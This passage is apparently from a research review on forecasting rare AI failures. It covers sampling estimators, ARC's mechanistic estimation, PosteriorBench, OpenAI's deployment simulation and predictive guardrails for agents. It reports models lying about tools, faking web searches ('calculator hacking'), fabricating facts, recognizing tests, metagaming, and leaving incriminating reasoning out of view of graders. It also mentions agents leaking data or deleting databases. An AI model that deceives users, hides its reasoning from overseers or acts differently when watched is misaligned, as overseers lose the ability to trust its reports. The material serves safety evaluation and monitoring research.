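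Both versions of importance sampling beat QLD, which beat a simple Gaussian fit. The Gaussian fit did barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The version of importance sampling that treats each position separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk version did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

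Wu and Hilton nevertheless remained interested in activations, because searching can't work in some cases. If a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible. But anyone who knows how the function works can estimate the probability of that output by treating the output as random. A search would face a similar problem with a model that misbehaved only after seeing a secret password.

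The ranking also depended on how the researchers handled estimates of zero, for which the loss is infinite. They adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero, while QLD tended to overestimate.

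They also introduced another activation method, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let $s$ measure how close a set of activations is to producing the target token, with the token appearing once $s$ reaches the last of the rising levels $L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_K$. Then

$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

Six steps with a probability of 10% each would give an overall probability of one in a million. At each step, the algorithm discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and randomly shifts the copies, while keeping them typical of a distribution fitted to the model's real activations.

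When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method had the lowest loss on the one- and four-layer models and about tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because it usually overestimated. A developer deciding whether to release a model might therefore reasonably prefer QLD, though someone deciding which of many alarms to investigate might not. The new method also made some severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor match between the fitted distribution and the model's real activations.

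These experiments are far from forecasting an agent's misbehavior. They use very small models, inputs of mostly random tokens, and outputs of a single token, which a developer could simply block.

### Estimating from the weights without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton worked on this problem, has since tried to do without sampling altogether. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of why this might be possible. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Someone who understands the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities to get a $10^{-18}$ chance of catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million samples, whereas seeing a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$.

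ARC's broader conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every neural network there is an explanation of its structure, roughly no larger than the network, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does. With enough time to run the network $N$ times, the algorithm's squared error should be no more than

$$\frac{\text{variance of the output}}{N}$$

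which is what $N$ random samples achieve on average. An explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer, so the full version requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. A stronger version holds that finding the explanation takes no longer than training the network did, so a developer would pay about twice the cost of training.

Here the explanation is part of the forecasting procedure, because its purpose is to produce a probability. Unlike a circuit diagram, ARC expects it to be written in a formal language and perhaps to be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. An overseer would learn the probability of a failure from it, but might not learn what to fix.

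ARC's first substantial result on neural networks of realistic width came in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights, as networks have before training. They estimated the average output over random Gaussian inputs without running the network on any input.

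The algorithm keeps a summary of how the activations are distributed and updates it layer by layer. A single ReLU neuron shows how this can replace sampling. The neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the neuron's average output is exactly $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. In a deep network the activations are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the algorithm also tracks the deviations, using cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariances. All cumulants of a Gaussian distribution are zero from the third order on, so these higher cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

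Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth and under some technical conditions, the best version reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, it needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for networks with four. For networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

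The advantage was larger for rare events. The researchers used the algorithm to estimate how often a final neuron's input would exceed 3, giving it about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's error was still under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000, and the algorithm beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

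These savings are in arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimized it for the hardware, according to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026). A much bigger obstacle is that the method relies on random weights. Training can make particular high-order deviations important, and the algorithm has no way to identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice" updated at every step of training. ARC compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would cover trained networks, is still missing, and ARC expects it to be much harder.

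*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's aim of developing a method that would let an overseer estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without ever having seen one. If ARC succeeds, developers could also train a model to lower that estimate directly. So far, the method works only on untrained networks, so it can't yet forecast the behavior of any model in use.

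### Collecting examples of a rare failure

A probability doesn't show what a failure would look like. To fix a model, a developer also needs examples, ideally in the same proportions in which they would occur in use. *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests methods for producing them. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, define the target as the model's own distribution over responses, restricted to those that show the behavior. If $S$ is the set of such responses, each response $y$ in it should appear with probability

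$$p_S(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)}$$

Statisticians call this a posterior distribution. The developer can get perfect examples by sampling responses as usual and discarding every one outside $S$, but for a behavior with a probability of one in 100,000, each example takes about 100,000 responses.

To learn the right answers, Xun and colleagues generated 50 million responses to each of 20 real user prompts, a billion in total, with the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. They then used a simple text search to find responses with any of seven features, such as profanity, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins. Most of these features are harmless stand-ins for unwanted behavior, chosen because a computer can recognize them exactly. Each of the benchmark's 21 tasks pairs a prompt with a feature, and the probability that a response contains the feature ranges from about one in 100,000 to one in ten across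 the tasks.

A method has to build a sampler that shows the behavior at least 10% of the time. Xun and colleagues then compare its examples, distributed as $q_S$, with the real ones using two divergences:

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{y \in S} p_S(y)\,\big(\ln p_S(y) - \ln q_S(y)\big)$$

$$\text{realism} = \sum_{y \in S} q_S(y)\,\big(\ln q_S(y) - \ln p_S(y)\big)$$

A perfect sampler has a coverage score and a realism score of zero. The coverage score is high if the sampler misses types of failure that occur, and the realism score is high if the sampler produces failures the model would hardly ever produce. The benchmark caps each response's contribution to the coverage score at 50. It measures a method's compute by the number of times the method runs the model while building the sampler.

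The researchers compared three main approaches. Fine-tuning collects real examples by ordinary sampling and trains a copy of the model on them. Prompting has another language model write many system prompts that might bring out the behavior, and picks the one that seems to give the most realistic examples. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to push it toward the behavior. On a task that asked for the meaning of "get sandbagged" and looked for profanity in the answer, which occurs naturally about once in 18,000 responses, they did as follows:

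| Method | Model runs to build | Coverage | Realism | Example responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 | A plausible definition that happens to contain a swear word |
| Prompting | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 | Swearing at the user, then a strange remark about woods |
| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 | Mostly gibberish |

These scores are for one task and are not averages. A coverage score of 3.1 means that the sampler is about 20 times less likely than the true distribution to produce a typical real example. At a score of 25.1, it is about 80 billion times less likely.

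Across all 21 tasks, the pattern was similar but less extreme. Prompting and steering took little compute, but their scores hardly improved after about 100,000 runs. Fine-tuning usually failed to reach the 10% threshold with few runs, but it caught up with prompting and steering at about a million runs and kept improving. With about 500,000 runs, its average scores were 10.0 for coverage and 17.2 for realism. Four families of more sophisticated training methods from earlier research did no better overall with the same amount of compute.

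Steering was the least predictable. It passed the threshold every time on 12 tasks and never on the other nine, depending on the behavior rather than its rarity. For example, it passed for profanity and Chinese characters but failed for mentions of goblins or ChatGPT. Passing meant little on the profanity task above, because the steered model swore but no longer wrote sentences.

The researchers also blended a sampler's predictions with the original model's for the first few tokens, then let the original model finish the response. This took fairly little compute and improved both scores for every method they tried it on. Prompting and steering still had high divergences on two models with about 30 billion parameters. All the methods did worse on two subtler behaviors that only a language model could recognize. For one of these, in which the model encourages a user to harm themselves, even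 a direct instruction never reached the 10% threshold.

A sampler can also serve as the distribution $q$ in importance sampling to estimate the probability of the failure. With 960 samples each, the better prompting methods were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning at its largest budget, about four million runs, was off by a factor of about four. But that budget includes roughly three million ordinary responses from the original model. Even on the rarest task, these would contain about 30 real examples of the failure, and counting them would usually give the probability to within about 20%. Fine-tuning on this scale is therefore a poor way to estimate how often a failure happens, though it gives a developer many more realistic examples to study. Prompting is more useful for a rough estimate, since a developer who could generate only 19,000 ordinary responses would probably see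 no failures at all on the rarest tasks.

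## OpenAI's simulated deployments

Many failures are common enough to appear in testing, but their rate in a test is a poor forecast if the test doesn't resemble real use. Developers often build tests from prompts that have caused trouble before. GPT-5.4, for example, produced harassing content on 21% of OpenAI's difficult prompts for this category, but in only about 0.06% of its replies to ChatGPT users.

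Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a more direct method at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often the newer model misbehaved. This method, which they call deployment simulation, is black-box, although the graders also read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

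### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, $Y$. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model, $X$, write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and settle on a fixed grading prompt for each. A grader model labels the replies, and the share with label $c$ is the forecast, $r_c(X \to Y)$.
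5. After release, run the same graders on $X$'s real conversations and compare the forecast with the observed rate, $r_c(X)$.

Because the graders stay the same, a mistake they make equally often in both places barely affects the comparison, though it makes both rates wrong.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results describe ordinary chats.

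OpenAI tracked 20 categories of behavior, with GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven cover harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast by its ratio to the observed rate, whichever way round makes the ratio at least 1:

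$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{observed}}},\ \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

If 10 in 100,000 replies show a behavior, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. That was also the median error across the releases, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to useless. These are some of them, per 100,000 replies:

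| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

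The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was a tiny fraction of GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was three times GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

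Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because some behaviors are a hundred times more common than others and mostly stay that way. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

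The researchers' own statistical test also found no overall gain over repeating the previous rate. If a behavior appears in $K$ of $N$ replies, a forecast of $p$ gets the score

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big)$$

A lower score means the forecast gave a higher probability to what happened. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). This score gives most weight to common behaviors. The simulation's much better score on lying about tools roughly canceled its worse score on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

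The simulation looks better on behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of 11 such categories, compared with 3 of 9 where the rate changed less. This is partly automatic, since a forecast of no change must do badly on the categories that changed most, and nobody knows which those are before release. But developers most need to know about large changes, which a forecast of no change can never predict.

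### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know which behaviors will become more common. To predict this, Williams and colleagues compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so a bias that affects both largely cancels out. For example, the simulated harassment rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were 34.2 and 29.2 per 100,000, about half the real rates of 70.4 and 56.0. But both the simulated and real rates fell from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

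They compared these predictions with ones based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's usual test sets of difficult prompts, which cover nine of the categories. Across three releases, 13 rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). The simulation was wrong only about the rate of sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Over all 20 categories, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

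The gap between 92% and 54% comes from a small sample. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties in which no model had failed any of its prompts about extremism, so it predicted no change. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. There is decent but not strong evidence that the simulation predicts large changes better, and no sign that it does so for small ones.

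### When the researchers made the forecasts

The forecasts for GPT-5 models before GPT-5.4 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts used a method that OpenAI did not have when it released the model.

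The change affected the results. The original March forecasts did not clearly beat either the previous rate (p = 0.64) or estimates from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). The researchers then found an error in each baseline's calculations, and both errors had favored the simulation. After the corrections, the comparison with Challenging Prompts gave p = 0.047. They say this result shouldn't count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes.

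OpenAI could not have learned much more from the March forecasts than from the simpler methods in time for the release decision. The April forecasts are a fairer test of the improved method, but to find out how much it helps in practice, the researchers would need to register a forecast before a release and leave it unchanged.

### Why the largest errors occurred

A simulation can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulated setting differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after release by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. The ratio of the forecast to the observed rate then splits into two factors:

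$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right shows the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's, with the same model and simulated setting in both. The second compares GPT-5.4 in the simulation with GPT-5.4 in real use, on conversations from the same source. If the simulated setting matched real use perfectly, the second factor would be 1.

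The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the biggest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the setting must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on. They say they have since fixed this.

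This is fairly encouraging, because a developer can copy its own software more easily than it can predict how users will change. The developer can also check for this kind of error before release by replaying the current model on that model's own conversations and comparing the simulated rates of each behavior with the real ones. If the simulation gets a behavior badly wrong for the current model, the developer has good reason to distrust the forecast for the next one.

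The small effect of changing conversations is less reassuring because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work for a model with quite new capabilities. Even within a single release, rates for a typical category varied more from week to week than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers think sampling only the most recent conversations would have worked better than sampling from a long period.

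### Finding misbehavior that nobody listed

Calculator hacking is also the best example of the third step, the audit for new kinds of misbehavior. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases. They audited a simulation of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behavior before release. They call this limited evidence because it is a single case, the behavior was fairly common, and they ran the audit afterwards. Simulation could therefore reveal calculator hacking in one model, but it badly underestimated how common the behavior would be in a later one.

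The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of misbehavior. To say what this rules out, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They then calculated the lowest rate, $\theta$, at which a behavior would very probably appear that often:

$$\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(N, \theta) < 10\big] \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

Dividing by 10 allows for up to ten new behaviors while keeping the chance of missing any of them at 5%. With $N$ at about 700,000 conversations, $\theta$ is about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000, so a behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average. The result assumes that the audit catches every behavior that appears ten times, which one successful case can't establish.

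For behaviors that already have a grader, OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about one in 200,000 messages.

### Whether models can tell they are in a simulation

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make any forecast from the test too optimistic. Williams and colleagues checked for this using GPT-5.2 as both the model under test and the judge. They asked the judge whether each conversation was real or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how its overseers will grade or monitor it.

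| | Real use | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The judge flagged slightly fewer simulated conversations than real ones as tests. Every simulated conversation is a test, so a judge that could recognize simulations should have flagged more of them. Conventional tests were easy to recognize from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When the judge wrongly flagged a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

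The lower rates in the second and third rows may show that the simulation ran too smoothly. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happened less in simulations without simulated tools.

These checks used the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had started. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation that its predecessor started, and it might notice that it would not have written the earlier replies. A model could also recognize a test without mentioning it in writing, and researchers can investigate that only by looking at the model's activations.

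### Simulating tools for a coding agent

Replaying a chat is easy because the model only has to write text, but a coding agent's next step depends on the results of its commands. Letting an unreleased agent run commands on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. Rebuilding every server and file as it was during the original session is usually impractical.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the results of the agent's commands. This model plays the same role as the world model in the Sokoban experiments, and it can go wrong in the same way if it predicts the environment badly. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and GPT-5.4 as the tool simulator. The simulator had four sources of help:

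- the original record of the task, so that a repeated command could return the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands safely
- a searchable database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to some network services

To measure realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four sources, about what it would get by guessing.

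This is a big improvement, but a convincing simulation can still give the wrong rate of misbehavior. Better evidence comes from GPT-5.4 replaying its own tasks, where its rates of misbehavior were close to those in real use. That comparison tests the simulated tools but not a forecast for a new agent. OpenAI did forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not publish observed rates for GPT-5.5 to compare with the forecast.

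They also point out that the original record helps less when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one. This makes an event like the PocketOS deletion harder to predict. If the old agent never tried to delete the database, the record doesn't include the server's response to a deletion request, so the simulator has to generate a plausible one.

### Forecasting from public conversations

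Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

The average error with WildChat was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given misbehavior, they were right 63.9% of the time, only somewhat better than guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for the deception categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

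An outside auditor could use WildChat to get a rough idea of which problems are common in a model and to compare models from different companies. The researchers warn that it may work better for OpenAI's models than for others because its conversations came from ChatGPT. It also contains little that would help forecast how agents behave.

### What a replay leaves out

Like any test based on counting, a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in importance sampling. They still consider adversarial testing necessary for rare, severe failures.

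The simulation also doesn't capture how users adapt to the new model. Each user message is a response to the old model, and the simulation normally ends after one reply from the new one. Conversations from before the release won't include a person who finds that the new model gives in after three requests, or who learns a new trick from other users. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, so this may matter little for ordinary users. It probably matters more for people deliberately trying to get around a model's safeguards.

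Replaying old conversations also can't reveal behavior that depends on conditions they don't contain. A model might behave well in chats but misuse access to a company's servers, or change its behavior after a certain date. It could pass a simulation of any size, because the forecast covers only situations like the ones in the sample. An explanation of the model's internal computation might reveal such a condition without anyone having to reproduce it.

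Finally, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. For example, they count a fabricated fact as deception only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false. If a new model left such knowledge out of its reasoning, its measured deception rate would fall even if it deceived users as often as earlier models did.

### Use in release decisions

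OpenAI had published such forecasts before the paper came out. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in April, used conversations with GPT-5.4 to estimate that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would be flagged for harassment before other safeguards took effect. OpenAI calls the method "still experimental" and acknowledges that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. The simulation also suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had produced false alarms.

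The method was more prominent by September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior that was harder to see, and the number of flags alone can't show how much. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation among the company's ways of studying behavior during training and deployment.

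Testing before release still misses some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During internal use, it failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. The post doesn't say whether the existing evaluations included a simulated deployment, but one based on the shorter tasks of earlier models would have been unlikely to show what happens over a much longer run.

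The method has drawn little outside criticism. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, described the results for ordinary ChatGPT prompts as "fully mundane alignment concerns" and found the graph for coding agents hard to read. The first complaint is fair but hard to avoid, since a random sample of ordinary conversations will mostly contain ordinary problems. The research organization Transluce may provide more thorough scrutiny. In November 2026, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviors such as deception.

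## Guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's next action

A developer can use a simulated deployment to estimate how often an agent will misbehave, but not to stop a particular command. For that, the developer can use a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and can block it before it takes effect.

The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve each command, but people often approve dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked only 13.6% of these 1,053 commands, and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which classifiers built on language models decide whether to allow a command, blocked 89%.

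Some actions look harmless but cause trouble later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The project works, but other software that needed the old version breaks, and the user may have to reinstall the system. A predictive guardrail tries to catch such actions before they run by having a second model forecast their consequences.

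### A language model as world model

SafePred is a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It checks each action in four steps:

1. A language model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies.
2. The model writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen. It also writes a long-term forecast of whether the action will help with the task or create a problem that is hard to undo.
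3. The model lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts.

The language model has the same role as the world model in the Sokoban experiments, but it doesn't simulate the future move by move, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable. In one test, the agent was about to enter a made-up administrator password. SafePred forecast that the password could be exposed in logs or scripts, and the agent stopped and waited for the user to type the real one.

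With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks that complied with the safety policies from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks. On WASP, which tests whether text planted on websites can hijack an agent, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks, probably because the explanations steered it back to what the user wanted. The guardrail nearly doubled token use and raised the average running time from 79 to 233 seconds.

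SafePred was built to prevent delayed harm, but the evidence that it does so is weaker. The researchers identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks. Without a guardrail, the agent already complied with the policies in 93.2% of them, so SafePred's improvement to 100% amounts to three tasks. Adding general safety instructions to the agent's prompt also raised compliance to 100%, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. The researchers acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

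### Accumulated risk as a Markov chain

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) requires much less computation. It addresses sequences such as reading customers' emails, saving them to a file and sending a summary outside the company, where each step looks reasonable but together they leak private data. SafetyDrift therefore tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

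The researchers treat the sequence of levels as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A small example shows how this produces a forecast. Suppose that at each step, an agent at elevated risk stays there with probability 0.5, commits a violation with probability 0.3 and finishes its task with probability 0.2. Let $v_E$ be its chance of ever committing a violation. It either commits one now or stays where it is and faces the same chance again, so

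$$v_E = 0.3 + 0.5\,v_E \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_E = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6$$

Suppose an agent in the safe state stays there with probability 0.7, moves to elevated risk with probability 0.2 and finishes with probability 0.1. Its chance of an eventual violation is

$$v_S = 0.7\,v_S + 0.2\,v_E \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_S = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.3} = 0.4$$

For a chain with many states, let the matrix $Q$ hold the probabilities of moving between states in which the agent is still working, and let $R$ hold the probabilities of moving from each of them straight to a violation. The chances of an eventual violation are then

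$$v = (I - Q)^{-1}R$$

A monitor can also forecast only the near future. In the example, the chance of a violation within five steps is about 58% from the elevated-risk state and 25% from the safe state.

SafetyDrift's own chain has no "finished" state. If the agent in the example could never finish and stayed at elevated risk with probability 0.7, the first equation would become $v_E = 0.3 + 0.7\,v_E$, so $v_E$ would be 1. For the same reason, Dhodapkar and Pishori find that every agent that runs unsupervised forever will eventually violate safety. This result follows from how they built the chain and is weak evidence about real agents, which finish their tasks and stop. Dhodapkar and Pishori accept this and use five-step forecasts in practice.

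The probabilities were estimated from 285 of 357 recorded runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, and the other 72 runs were kept for testing. The chance of a violation within five steps depended heavily on the type of task, so the monitor uses a separate chain for each type. The chance was 85% for an agent at mild risk in research and communication tasks, but below 5% from any risk level in system administration and debugging.

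SafetyDrift caught 94.7% of the test runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps beforehand, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones. A language model that judged each action separately caught 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. Looking up a forecast takes less than a microsecond, but a language model must first classify about 15% of actions.

In these results, the type of task nearly determines whether a run ends in a violation. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs did, compared with six of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without looking at the agent's behavior, would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set, with false alarms on 12% of the safe runs. SafetyDrift's forecasts therefore add little to knowing the type of task, except perhaps about when to step in. The violation labels are also uncertain,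 because the classifier records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the data from the email first.

### Results on other benchmarks

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, compared SafePred with their own guardrail. On four benchmarks, SafePred flagged between 14.7% and 37.5% of unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. In its developers' tests, it had eliminated more than 90% of violations. Lin and colleagues had a stake in the result, and the two teams measured somewhat different things. But SafePred's developers had also taken its policies from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks they used, so it had a good description of what those benchmarks counted as unsafe.

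DreamGuard uses a small recurrent network to predict a compressed summary of the agent's next state instead of a written description. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues trained it on SafetyDrift's runs. On held-out SafetyDrift runs, it caught 96.3% of unsafe runs, with false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. On the three other benchmarks, it caught 74–77%, with false alarms on 10–29%. Distribution shift substantially reduced its performance, but it still did much better than SafePred.

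### Optional and required forecasts

Tests of a whole guardrail don't show whether its forecasts are what makes the agent safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, investigated this with four acting models and forecasts in the style of SafePred. In most tests, the same model chose the actions and predicted their consequences. They compared three settings:

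- **No prediction.** The agent acts without forecasts.
- **Prediction-informed.** The agent can ask for a forecast and is free to ignore it.
- **Prediction-constrained.** The guardrail checks proposed actions, blocks those it considers too risky and asks the agent to revise them.

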